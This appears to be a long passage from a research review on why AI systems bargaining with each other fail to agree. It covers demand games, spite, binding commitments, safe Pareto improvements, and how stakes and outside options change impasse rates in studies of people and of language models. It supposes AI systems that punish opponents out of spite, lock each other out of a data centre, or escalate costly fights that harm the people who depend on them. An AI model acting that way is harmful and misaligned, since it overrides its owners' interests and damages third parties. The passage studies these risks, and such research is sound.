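All of this concerns conflict that leaves every AI system involved worse off than some other outcome would have. Clifton and colleagues distinguish it from conflict that is bad for people but not for at least one of the systems. A purely spiteful system, for instance, wants whatever is worst for its opponent. An unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Two unforgiving systems that want different settlements would act as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

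If a system loses nothing by fighting, no settlement is better for both sides than a fight. Its refusal to settle is then warranted under the definition used here, even if the fight ruins a data centre that people depend on. Clifton and colleagues consider the pure cases unlikely. They worry more about milder versions, because some spite or a taste for risk would narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. They suggest that training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, a system can succeed by hurting its opponents as well as by doing well itself.

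Experimenters who count every failed demand game as an impasse assume that the models are trying to win tokens. A model that chose only according to the gap between its own score and its opponent's would have no reason to prefer a 50–50 split to a round in which both get nothing, since the gap is zero in both. The resulting failures would look in the data exactly like ones caused by uncertainty. To tell spite from uncertainty, an experimenter could let a model give up tokens to reduce its opponent's score. Better forecasts of the opponent would help only with failures caused by uncertainty.

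### Talking, backing down and mediation

Real disputants can usually talk, lower their demands or call in a mediator, but the rules of a one-shot demand game exclude all three. The game is probably a poor model of most present-day disputes, because the owner of an AI system can usually overrule it and a demand that exists only in a prompt doesn't bind anyone.

Talk is only a limited help, though. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' traffic study could exchange messages, but under aggressive instructions they still failed in most of their negotiations. Messages can carry threats as well as information. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models negotiate over shared resources under a rule that annuls both sides' payoffs if they take too much. The paper's scheme for labelling the conversations includes a category for threats, such as an agent saying it will take all the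 stone, and so wipe out both payoffs, unless its partner takes none. A neutral reminder of the rule does not count as a threat, even though it describes the same outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by the economist Matthew Rabin, showing that talking before a bargaining game guarantees each player a minimum payoff if the players know each other's strategies exactly, but not if they may be wrong about them.

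An agent willing to back down can also be exploited if the other side expects it to. Suppose Alice announces that she wants 60 but will settle for 40 if the demands clash. Bob's best reply is to demand 60, which leaves Alice with 40. DiGiovanni points out that an agent who foresees this may prefer a demand that it cannot revoke. A mediator who splits the difference also gives each side a reason to demand more. If both sides demand 60, the excess is 20, so each gives up 10 and gets 50. But if Bob demands 80 instead, the excess is 40, so each gives up 20 and Bob gets 60.

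These replies show why a disputant might refuse to be flexible, but not that most do. Business negotiators routinely revise their demands despite the incentive to look immovable. The replies are stronger for AI systems only to the extent that such systems can bind themselves in ways people can't.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Some of the same researchers raise a more hopeful objection, that agents able to read each other's programs might keep their demands and still agree in advance on what happens if the demands clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of a **safe Pareto improvement**, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In one example from the paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties about to go to war over territory tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which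 each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Neither side has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness. In the earlier numerical example, the lottery would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 30 for fighting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build such arrangements from what they call renegotiation programs. Each owner starts with the program it would have used anyway. The renegotiation program works out what the two original programs would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, they carry it out. If their proposals differ, they fall back on the original programs. In the scheduling example, the two stubborn assistants could agree to meet in the third slot, which gives each owner 1 instead of nothing.

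Each side may insist on a different improvement, which recreates the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and the programs choose from the overlap. The researchers prove that, given certain beliefs, each player has no reason to refuse a set wide enough to guarantee both players a minimum. Each player's minimum is the worst payoff they could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side could do better without making the other worse off.

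In a plain demand game, that guarantee has no value. Splits of 100–0 and 0–100 are both efficient because they waste no tokens, so each player's worst efficient payoff is zero, the same as in an impasse. Two fully transparent agents could adopt the safeguard and still fail to agree just as often as before.

The guarantee matters when fighting is worse than giving in completely. *Update for readers*, a plainer account of the same result, describes two nations dividing a territory worth 100, where war would cost each of them 50. If war would leave both nations worse off than surrender, the safeguard ensures that neither does worse than if it had surrendered the entire territory. In the standoff where fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, both sides do better by fighting than by surrendering, so the guarantee adds nothing. They might still agree to something better, such as the lottery, but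 DiGiovanni and colleagues show that some beliefs would lead them not to. The safeguard protects against catastrophe, but demands could clash as often as before. A laboratory rate that correctly predicted those clashes would then greatly overstate the damage.

It is also uncertain whether AI systems would adopt it. The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, that the owners commit independently, and that neither side expects the other to punish an offer to renegotiate. The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a weakness in the last assumption. If Alice offers the guaranteed minimum to anyone who renegotiates at all, Bob has little to lose by bargaining harder against her. *Update for readers* calls this step of the argument "pretty questionable". The proposed fix is for Alice to make the offer only if Bob does not respond by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks this should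 work but has not yet confirmed it formally.

A safety net might also encourage bigger demands. An agent that would have asked for 50 when a clash meant war may ask for 60 when a clash means a lottery, so its counterpart may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni expects that advanced systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements unprompted, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by making crude, hasty commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments. So far it has only informal evidence that current models mostly reason poorly about the idea.

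Later work relaxes some of the transparency requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that the other side can verify only after the event. In one version, the players promise to act in the real game according to the result of a "token game", which they play first and whose outcome means nothing in itself. Parties would not need to read each other's code, but they would still have to find a suitable arrangement, and in some settings it is computationally hard even to decide whether one exists.

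### When a standoff resembles a one-shot demand game

The resemblance is closest when each system makes an irrevocable demand before it can learn the other's, and the two have no procedure for dealing with incompatible demands. The most important factor is whether a system can commit faster than its opponent can check what it has done.

In the data-centre dispute, for example, both owners might go home for the night and leave their systems with authority to seize machines. If each system starts a script that will lock the other out unless its own side gets 60 of the 100 machines, and neither can see the other's script until it runs, they are in a demand game with machines in place of tokens. Alternating offers would be a much better model if the same two systems traded proposals for a week, with their owners on the phone and a court available. The two drone forces would be closer to the demand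 game if jamming had cut them off from their commanders, since nobody could then withdraw the orders to hold the airfield.

Even in the overnight case, the laboratory rate could easily be wrong, because it depends on what each side expects the other to demand. When two players in equal positions divide 100 tokens, 50–50 is the obvious split, and each can demand 50 fairly safely because the other will probably think of it too. Most real disputes are less symmetrical, as *Update for readers* notes. If one company paid for the building and the other owns most of the machines, there may be good reasons for 50–50, 70–30 and 20–80. Each system could then commit to the split that favours its owner, with decent grounds for expecting the other to arrive at the same split. In this respect, a rate from the symmetrical game is more likely to be too low than too high.

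## Whether larger stakes change the rate of disagreement

A data centre is also worth far more than 100 tokens. The **stakes** of a dispute are how much the sides can win or lose, as distinct from the relative sizes of the payoffs. Larger stakes might make two systems take more care to avoid an impasse, because they would lose more, or hold out harder for the bigger prize. Both guesses are reasonable, but standard game theory predicts neither effect.

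### Why the size of the prize might not matter

The earlier player preferred an 85 per cent chance of 50 tokens to a certain 40. If every token becomes a thousand times more valuable, demanding 50 is worth 42,500 on average and demanding 40 is worth 40,000, so 50 is still the better choice. In any game, multiplying all of a player's utilities by the same positive number leaves every comparison between its options unchanged, so its best responses don't change either. This property is called **scale invariance**.

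The result is about utilities, which measure how much a player wants each outcome and need not grow in proportion to money. Suppose the same player has savings of $1,000 and values money logarithmically, so that each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it. When the prize is $100, the sums are small compared with its savings, and it still does best to demand 50 per cent of the prize. When the prize is $100,000, it prefers a guaranteed $40,000 to an 85 per cent chance of $50,000, so it demands 40 per cent. By its own estimate, the risk of an impasse falls from 15 per cent to zero.

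Caution on one side can also make the other side bolder. Suppose Alice has the same savings and preferences, and thinks Bob will demand either 40 or 60 per cent of the money. With $100 at stake, she should demand 60 per cent if she is more than 67 per cent sure that Bob will demand 40. With $100,000 at stake, she needs to be more than 90 per cent sure, so the larger stakes make her more cautious. But if she is also convinced that stakes this large will make Bob careful, she may still demand 60 per cent. If Bob reasons the same way about her, both will demand 60 per cent and they will fail to agree.

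Concern for fairness can also make the rate of disagreement depend on the stakes. A responder who would pay up to $5 to punish a stingy proposer will reject 10 per cent of $10 but accept 10 per cent of $1,000. If the responder's anger grew in proportion to the sum, the stakes would make no difference. Players may also be more attentive when more is at stake, and so make fewer careless mistakes about the rules or each other.

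Finally, some costs do not grow with the prize. If the prize in the numerical version of Fearon's model grows from 100 to 1,000 and fighting still costs each side 10, the settlement range stays 20 wide but falls from 20 to 2 per cent of the prize. This is a different game, not just a larger one, because the losses from failing to agree have shrunk relative to the prize.

### Rejected offers among people

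Economists have mostly used the ultimatum game, where every rejection is an impasse, to test how stakes affect people. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. Rejections were less common when the sum was larger. This is only moderately strong evidence about stakes, since experiments with larger sums may also differ in country, participants or procedure.

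Experiments that vary only the sum are more convincing, but large sums are expensive, so researchers have often run them in countries where wages are low. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, raised the sum by a factor of 25 in the Slovak Republic, up to about 25 hours' wages, and found that responders rejected less often when the stakes were higher. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, used sums of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending in Indonesia. Responders there also became more willing to accept a given percentage of the sum as the stakes rose, although play did not consistently move toward what the theory predicts for selfish players.

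Neither experiment produced much evidence about very unfair offers, because few people make them. If most proposers offer 40 or 50 per cent, the experimenter rarely sees how a responder would react to 10 per cent. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, designed an experiment to produce frequent low offers. They ran it in Indian villages with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest being roughly a year's income. They point out that many people might refuse 1 per cent of ten dollars, but it is hard to imagine many refusing 1 per cent of ten million.

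The results fit that intuition, though only at the top of the range. According to a summary of the experiment, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stakes. At the second-highest stakes, about a month's income, they still rejected more than a quarter. Even a tenth of that sum was about two days' wages, so some villagers probably gave up a good deal of money to punish an unfair offer.

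One rejection in 24 is weak evidence on its own, because it is compatible with a true rejection rate as high as about 21 per cent. But proposers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose, which would normally lead to more rejections, and Andersen and colleagues also found that responders were less likely to reject the same percentage when the sum was larger. Together with the earlier experiments, this is fairly good evidence that people are less willing to refuse a firm offer when refusing costs them more.

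### Why steady offers are compatible with fewer rejections

A later meta-analysis, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), seems at first to contradict this. It pooled 31 comparisons between smaller and larger stakes from 21 papers with 3,233 participants. In the 13 comparisons from ultimatum games, the effect of stakes on the offered share was almost zero (*d* = 0.02, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so if offers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.02 would be a difference of 0.2 percentage points.

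This result is about proposers' offers, so it is compatible with the fall in responders' rejections. Suppose a fifth of all offers are stingy and responders reject only those, turning down half of them when the sum is small and a tenth when it is large. The impasse rate then falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, although proposers haven't changed their offers. Larney and colleagues say that their results do not cover responders, and that high stakes might make people less willing to reject.

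Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered a smaller share of larger sums, which conflicts with what Larney and colleagues found. The difference may be due to which studies they included. Larney and colleagues used only experiments that varied real stakes, and they excluded games with certain complications, such as a responder who did not know the sum. But they had little data on large stakes, as the median high-stakes condition in the ultimatum game was only $100.

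The same meta-analysis suggests why offers hold steady. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, people gave away a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger (*d* = 0.14). Larney and colleagues had expected a stronger effect there than in the ultimatum game, because an ultimatum proposer who is tempted to keep more of a large sum also has more to lose if the offer is rejected. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the difference between the two games was not statistically clear.

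If responders do become more accepting when the stakes rise, proposers could offer less, and they may learn this with practice. Slonim and Roth found that inexperienced players changed their behaviour little when the stakes changed, but that offers in the high-stakes games slowly declined as players gained experience. Lower offers could provoke more rejections, so the fall in impasses seen in a one-off game might shrink once proposers have learned to offer less.

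These experiments also don't show how larger stakes would affect the rate of disagreement in a demand game. Unlike anyone in a demand game, a responder in the ultimatum game knows exactly how much they would lose by refusing and can prevent an impasse by accepting the offer.

The human evidence applies most directly to a standoff in which one side has made a binding commitment and the other must yield or fight. If AI systems respond to stakes as people do, larger stakes should make the other side more likely to yield. But this also makes committing first more attractive. If each system expects the other to yield when a great deal is at stake, both may hurry to commit, and incompatible commitments could become more common.

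### Nominal and real stakes

Experimenters can raise the stakes for a person by offering more money, but with a language model they usually just write a larger number in the prompt. That number is a **nominal stake**. A **real stake** is a consequence that affects what the player is trying to achieve. A villager who rejects an offer of 2,000 rupees goes home without the money, but no one has shown that a model loses anything that matters to it by rejecting $2,000 in a prompt.

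Larney and colleagues excluded 11 papers because the stakes were hypothetical. They reasoned that people take real stakes more seriously and may not treat one imaginary sum differently from another. The same rule would exclude every language model experiment described here.

Nominal stakes can still change what a model does, since it may imitate the many people in its training text who treat $10,000 differently from $10. But then its response to the number would be weak evidence of how it would respond to an actual consequence. It might appear cautious only because it is repeating how people talk about large sums. A model that ignored the number might still become very cautious when an impasse would prevent it from finishing its task. Making the story more dramatic, even to the point of nuclear war, doesn't solve this problem, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

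### The prisoner's dilemma at ten scales

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether models' choices are scale-invariant. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma framed as a criminal interrogation, in which each player tried to keep its total penalty low. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000.

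Each of five models played copies of itself for ten rounds, without exchanging messages. There were 10,000 games in total, spread evenly over the ten scales, five languages and every pairing of two short instructions ("You are cooperative" and "You are selfish"). A player that cared only about the stated penalties should have behaved the same way at every scale. None of the five models did:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
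|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models changed in different ways as the penalties grew. Grok mostly betrayed when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes. GPT-5.4 Nano also became more cooperative before levelling off. Qwen became slightly less cooperative, while Claude's cooperation rate dipped at some of the fractional scales and then recovered. These changes partly cancelled out, so the average across all five models varied by only 15 percentage points, less than three of the models did individually.

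The changes were largest at the bottom of the range, where the prompt contained fractions such as 0.02 and 0.1. Between factors of 1 and 1,000, Han and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. The large swing in Grok's behaviour is therefore better evidence of how it handles very small numbers than of how it handles high stakes.

The effect of the instructions changed with the scale in a way that is hard to describe as a response to stakes. Claude cooperated about 21 percentage points more when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish at the larger scales, but about 22 points less at the two smallest. Gemini's response also reversed. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale, for unknown reasons. Han and colleagues checked that their software scored the choices correctly, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show that the models understood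 the game.

The effect of scale has four proposed explanations, and more than one could be true. The story and the instructions in the prompt stay the same when the penalties change, so they may influence the models more when the penalties are small. Models may process fractions differently because fractional payoffs are rare in text. Companies may have trained their models differently. Or the models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the last has much to do with stakes as people ordinarily understand them.

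The experiment also doesn't test how larger stakes affect impasses. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, betrayal gives a player the lower penalty whatever the other does, so the player doesn't need to forecast the other's choice. Success in a demand game depends on such forecasts. A change in the size of the stakes that makes a model more cooperative could leave its forecasts unchanged or make them worse.

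Still, the sensitivity to small numbers is a reason to check existing impasse rates. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' traffic study made claims between 0 and 1, the range where Han and colleagues saw the largest shifts. If the agents had claimed percentages instead of fractions, their impasse rate might have been different, but nobody has tested this.

### Ultimatum offers from $10 to $10,000

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, come closer to measuring disagreement. They had six models play the ultimatum game with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. Some prompts told the model to act for itself, and others asked it to advise a person. The opponent was either a human or another AI. Five of the models were small enough to run on a consumer laptop, and the sixth was GPT-5 mini.

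As proposers, the models named the amount they would offer. As responders, they named the smallest share they would accept. The next table gives the average change in each answer, in percentage points, when the sum becomes ten times larger:

| Model | Share offered | Smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | −5.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | +5.7 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.3 | 0.0 |
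| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −13.2 | −4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | −9.3 | +2.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | −5.5 | +0.4 |

The two changes for GPT-5 mini and the change in Mistral's minimum are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the six models offered a smaller share of larger sums. The largest effect was in Llama 3.2, whose average offer fell from a very generous 83 per cent of $10 to about 43 per cent of $10,000. People's offers hardly change with the stakes, so most of these models did not behave like people in this respect.

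Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally come closer to the textbook prediction (tiny offers, readily accepted) as the stakes rise. Their experiment can't show whether this makes impasses rarer, even though two textbook players always agree, because they never presented an offer to a responder who could reject it. One can only compare what a model offered with what it said it would accept.

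For Gemma, the comparison suggests the opposite. When it acted for itself against another AI, the fitted trend in its offers fell from about 50 per cent of $10 to about 5 per cent of $10,000, while the smallest share it would accept from another AI fell only from about 19 to 16 per cent. Two copies of Gemma would therefore probably agree over $10 and fail to agree over $10,000, even though both the offers and the minimums moved towards the textbook prediction.

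The fitted trends are straight lines through four sums, so they may be wrong for any one of them. But another of Araujo and Uhlig's calculations supports the same conclusion. They estimated how much of the best available payoff each proposer would lose, assuming that the lowest offer its opponent would accept was the proposer's own average minimum. Gemma's estimated loss against another AI was 65 per cent. Given its average offer of roughly 28 per cent, it would have lost about 12 per cent if its opponent had accepted every offer. A large part of the loss must therefore have come from offers below Gemma's own minimum.

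These results don't show that larger sums generally cause more impasses between models. Two copies of GPT-5 mini would have agreed at every sum, because the model offered 6 to 9 per cent and would accept a share close to zero. Llama 3.3 asked for a larger share as the sum grew, but it also offered other AIs more than 90 per cent. The choice of opponent could matter far more than the sum. Araujo and Uhlig did not pair different models, but if GPT-5 mini had made its usual offer to Mistral, which wanted nearly half, the two would presumably have failed to agree at any of the four sums.

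Even for Gemma, the direction of the stakes effect depended on whom it was acting for. When it advised a human who faced an AI, the share it recommended offering rose from almost nothing at $10 to around 86 per cent at $10,000, so a larger sum would have made agreement easier. An AI system in a standoff would normally act for an owner, so larger stakes could have the opposite effect on it from the one found in models that play for themselves.

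The stated minimums may also poorly predict how the models would respond to a real offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people are less willing to accept offers when they have to state in advance which ones they would take. If models do the same, a comparison based on stated minimums predicts too many impasses. Presenting the responder with each offer and recording whether it accepts would avoid this problem and would require very few resources. Araujo and Uhlig also discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers, keeping only 597 minimums from Llama 3.2 compared with 1,400 from Llama 3.3. This could distort the results if the discarded answers differed from the rest.

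### Separating the number from the consequence

A demand game could test nominal and real stakes separately. To test nominal stakes, an experimenter could describe the same prize as 1, 100 or 100,000 units and explain that its value is the same in each case. Any change in the impasse rate would then come from the size of the number. To test real stakes, the experimenter could keep the number at 100 and change what the units are worth. For example, two agents might each have a batch of files to process and bargain over the computing time they need. In one condition, an impasse would delay a small part of the work, and in the other it would leave the whole batch unfinished.

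An agent told and trained to finish a job probably has more reason to avoid failing at it than to avoid a score of zero in a game. But this would raise only the stakes of the agent's task, which may be very different from the stakes for its owner. In the dispute over the data centre, a system ordered to complete a night's work might treat the destruction of the building as equivalent to one unfinished batch, and bargain no more carefully than it would over a few hours of computing time.

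## Outside options and the cost of fighting

In a demand game, both sides get nothing if their claims add up to more than the amount available. Two AI systems that fail to agree over a data centre might instead carry on as before, try again the next day, find another partner or wipe each other's disks. Which deals each side should accept, and how much it should risk for a better one, depend on what it expects to have if they fail to agree.

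### What each side has if talks fail

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 machines. If A's outside option is worth *a* machines and B's is worth *b*, A's share has to be more than *a* and less than 100 − *b*. The settlement range is therefore 100 − *a* − *b* machines wide, and no range exists if the outside options add up to 100 or more.

| If talks fail | Worth to A | Worth to B | Shares for A that suit both |
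|---|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing, as in a demand game | 0 | 0 | 0–100 |
| Each keeps the machines it already has | 70 | 30 | none |
| They settle equally tomorrow, after losing a tenth | 45 | 45 | 45–55 |
| A rents machines elsewhere | 40 | 0 | 40–100 |
| They fight, as in the example from Fearon's model | 50 | 30 | 50–70 |
| They fight and wreck much more than the machines | −100 | −100 | 0–100 |

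If failed talks leave things as they are, moving machines from one side to the other can help only one of them, so the side that would lose machines has good reason to refuse. An agreement would have to create something new to benefit both. For example, if a truce let both sides stop using computing time to guard against each other, and this was worth 10 machines, A could end up with anywhere from its current 70 machines to 80. Without such a gain, talks could fail repeatedly without doing any harm.

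Each round of delay loses little, but the losses add up. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time, but they took three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the theoretical benchmark. After the cost of delay, the models kept only 66.2 per cent of the possible gains, while the benchmark kept 96.4 per cent. The models therefore lost about a third of the value even though only about 1 per cent of negotiations ended in impasse. If machines sit locked while two AI systems negotiate, delay could cause most of the losses in that standoff too.

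A side with a **rival partner** can make a deal elsewhere. If A can rent the equivalent of 40 machines, it should refuse any smaller share. If B also had an offer worth 70 machines, the two alternatives would total 110, more than the number being divided, and both sides should walk away. Zhu and colleagues point out that a side may reasonably reject a deal that only matches its outside option, for example to save effort or protect its reputation.

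If a fight destroys enough, the range is as wide as in the demand game, as in the last row of the table, because neither side can get more than all the machines. But both sides have much more reason to be careful if each would lose 100 from a failure than if each would get zero.

### A demand game with costly failure

An earlier example had a player who expected the other side to demand 40, 50 or 60 tokens with probabilities 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15. It did best to demand 50 and accept a 15 per cent risk of getting nothing. Its options look different if failure costs it 100 tokens:

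| Own demand | Average payoff if failure pays 0 | Average payoff if failure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| 60 | 9 | −76 |

A player who weighs the loss now demands 40. If the player loses *F* when bargaining fails, they should demand 50 rather than take a certain 40 only if the risk of failure is below 10/(50 + *F*). That limit is 20 per cent when a player who fails gets nothing, and about 7 per cent when they lose 100.

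A rigid player demands 50 in both cases, perhaps because its owner ordered it to or it has made a binding commitment. It still runs a 15 per cent risk of impasse, and now loses 100 tokens each time that happens. But if the other side has become cautious and demands only 40, the rigid player gets its 50 safely, which is one reason an owner might want a rigid system.

We can't tell from a laboratory impasse rate which kind of player produced it. Suppose every player must demand either 40 or 60, and two players clash only if both demand 60, in which case each loses *F*. Demanding 40 always yields 40. If a share *q* of the population demands 60, then demanding 60 yields 60 × (1 − *q*) − *qF* on average. The two demands are equally good when *q* = 20/(60 + *F*).

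If everyone responds to incentives and forecasts the others correctly, a third of players demand 60 when failure pays zero, and 11 per cent of pairs clash. When failure costs 100, only an eighth demand 60, and clashes fall to 1.6 per cent. If 30 per cent of players are instead rigid and always demand 60, a few responsive players also demand 60 when failure pays zero, and the clash rate is again 11 per cent. When failure costs 100, all the responsive players demand 40, but rigid players still clash with each other in 9 per cent of pairs.

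The same laboratory rate of 11 per cent would therefore be about seven times too high for the first population and nearly right for the second. It would also leave out the size of the losses. A laboratory clash wastes 100 tokens, so the average loss is about 11 tokens per pair. When failure is costly, a clash wastes those 100 tokens and takes another 100 from each side, so the second population loses about 27 tokens per pair.

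An experimenter could tell the two populations apart by changing the penalty for failure and seeing whose demands change. Affonso's battery includes two versions of Chicken that differ only in the penalty for a crash, so the published choices would allow a first comparison.

If the penalty for conflict is too small, even a model that is fully responsive to the other player will often look rigid. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-oss-120B plays a game in which two players assign disks on a board to themselves or to each other without communicating. If their assignments differ, both lose 20 per cent of the disk's value. With a penalty this small, a player maximising its average payoff should claim a disk unless it is at least 86 per cent sure that the other player will claim it too.

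### People who bargain before a fight

Experiments on people resemble a standoff more closely when failed talks lead to a contest. In one at the University of Virginia, 144 students bargained in pairs over $10. The first player made a demand, and the second either accepted it or made a counteroffer. If there was a counteroffer, the sum shrank to $9, and the first player either accepted the offer or started a fight. Fighting cost each side $2, and a lottery decided who got the $9. The first player's chance of winning was 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and both players knew it.

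Theory predicts no fights in this game, but the students fought in about a quarter of their interactions, whatever the balance of power. Stronger players demanded more, but their opponents were more cautious, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. The rate of fighting fell from about 30 per cent in the first five rounds to 22 per cent in the last five.

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, got a different result in Munich. Their 288 participants bargained over 549 points for 30 rounds, with changing partners. If a pair failed to agree, each player bought effort in a contest, and a player's chance of winning was its share of the total effort. A unit of effort cost the two players 4 and 5 points in nearly equal pairs, and 2 and 7 points in unequal pairs. Some participants made simultaneous demands, as in a demand game. For others, the computer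 proposed a division that reflected their strengths, and each player accepted or rejected it. The pairs fought at these rates:

| Procedure | Nearly equal pairs | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Proposed division | 33.6% | 35.9% |

The cost of fighting may explain the difference between Munich and Virginia. In Virginia it was always $4 in total, so the settlement range was equally wide at every balance of power. In Munich, players chose how much to spend on the contest, and theory predicts that unequal opponents spend less, which narrows the predicted settlement range from 49 to 35 per cent of the prize. But the range narrowed just as much for the pairs who received a proposed division, and their rate of fighting hardly rose.

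The bargaining procedure is a better explanation. When players made simultaneous demands, 67 per cent of demands in nearly equal pairs were for half the prize, compared with 13 per cent in unequal pairs. The stronger player in an unequal pair could expect about 60 per cent of the prize from fighting, so an even split was no longer acceptable. Players had no other obvious split to aim for and had to guess. The Virginia students took turns, so they could see the other side's demand before answering. This supports the earlier suspicion that impasse rates from symmetrical token games are too low for unequal sides that commit blindly.

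A mediator could suggest a division for the two sides to aim for, but this alone did little to prevent fighting. When Herbst and colleagues showed unequal pairs a suggested division before both players made their demands simultaneously, 51.2 per cent of pairs still fought. Asking both sides to accept or reject a proposal worked better, provided that it matched their strengths. In unequal pairs, the stronger player rejected a division designed for near-equals 45.4 per cent of the time, but rejected one that reflected its advantage only 8.6 per cent of the time.

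### Starting a fight after talks fail

In Munich, failed talks led straight to a contest, but in many disputes someone has to decide to fight. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, studied this decision with 316 students in Jena. Pairs negotiated over 200 units. If they failed to agree, the stronger player kept all 200 and the weaker player got 10, unless the weaker player escalated. Escalating cost both players the same amount and gave the weaker one a chance to win 80 of the 200.

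| Condition | Chance of winning | Cost to each player | Weaker player's average payoff from escalating | Failed talks | Decisions to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70% | 10 | 56 | 53% | 86% |
| High cost | 70% | 58 | 8 | 37% | 60% |
| Low chance | 10% | 10 | 8 | 49% | 56% |

In the high-cost condition 63 per cent of negotiations succeeded, and in the low-chance condition 51 per cent did, although every one should have failed if players were purely selfish and expected each other to be. The weaker player got 10 without escalating, so a selfish one would escalate only in the base condition. In the other two conditions, the stronger player would therefore insist on all 200, and the weaker player would want at least 10, so no split could satisfy both. But more than half of the weaker players' decisions in these conditions were to escalate at an expected loss, which made the threat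 to escalate more credible than theory assumed.

The high cost mainly affected the stronger players, who became less demanding, while the weaker players' offers and minimum demands did not change significantly. The low-chance condition made escalation just as unattractive to the weaker player on average, but it left the stronger player with an expected 182 units after escalation, compared with 86 under the high cost. Talks failed more often in the low-chance condition, which suggests that the stronger side's potential loss mattered most.

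A higher cost made fights rarer but did not reduce the total damage. Multiplying the rate of failed talks by the rate of escalation suggests that roughly 46 per cent of negotiations would end in a fight in the base condition and 22 per cent in the high-cost one. Each fight destroyed 20 units in the first condition and 116 in the second, so the average loss per negotiation rose from about 9 units to about 26. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, found a stronger deterrent effect in a game where one side's power grows over time. High fighting costs almost eliminated war when the rising side made a large enough first offer.

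Weaker players were also drawn to gambles. When pairs fought, Miettinen and colleagues gave some the average result for certain and others a random result. Players chose to escalate 56 per cent of the time when the result was certain and 73 per cent when it was random. The researchers suggest that people who have fallen behind feel the gap as a loss and take risks to close it. The Munich results fit this idea, since weaker players rejected about 30 per cent of proposed divisions and stronger players about 9 per cent. A weaker AI system may attack even when its chances are poor if AI systems have learned the same habit from human text. Otherwise, these human rates could be much too high for them.

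### Language models with something to fall back on

In the GLEE benchmark, a set of economic games played in ordinary language, the effect of a refusal depends on whether players have an outside option. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used the benchmark to test how well language models predict human decisions. In GLEE's bargaining game, both players get nothing if they run out of rounds. In its price negotiation game, either player can instead trade with an alternative partner called John, at no gain or loss. Without this option, a rejection would only delay the game, which would encourage players to accept bad prices.

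When experimenters let players exit, they have to separate players who want a better offer from players who are leaving. Shapira and colleagues count both as refusals of the current price. That works for studying whether people accept an offer, but it would be misleading in a count of impasses.

Shah and colleagues varied outside options. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Six scenarios gave one or both sides a strong alternative and plenty of time, or a weak alternative and little time. When GPT-4.1 mini had no background details about the house, its median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, although a stronger seller should have obtained a higher price and a stronger buyer a lower one. With those details, o4-mini reversed the expected pattern, settling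 at a median of $235,000 when the buyer was strong and $226,300 when the seller was strong.

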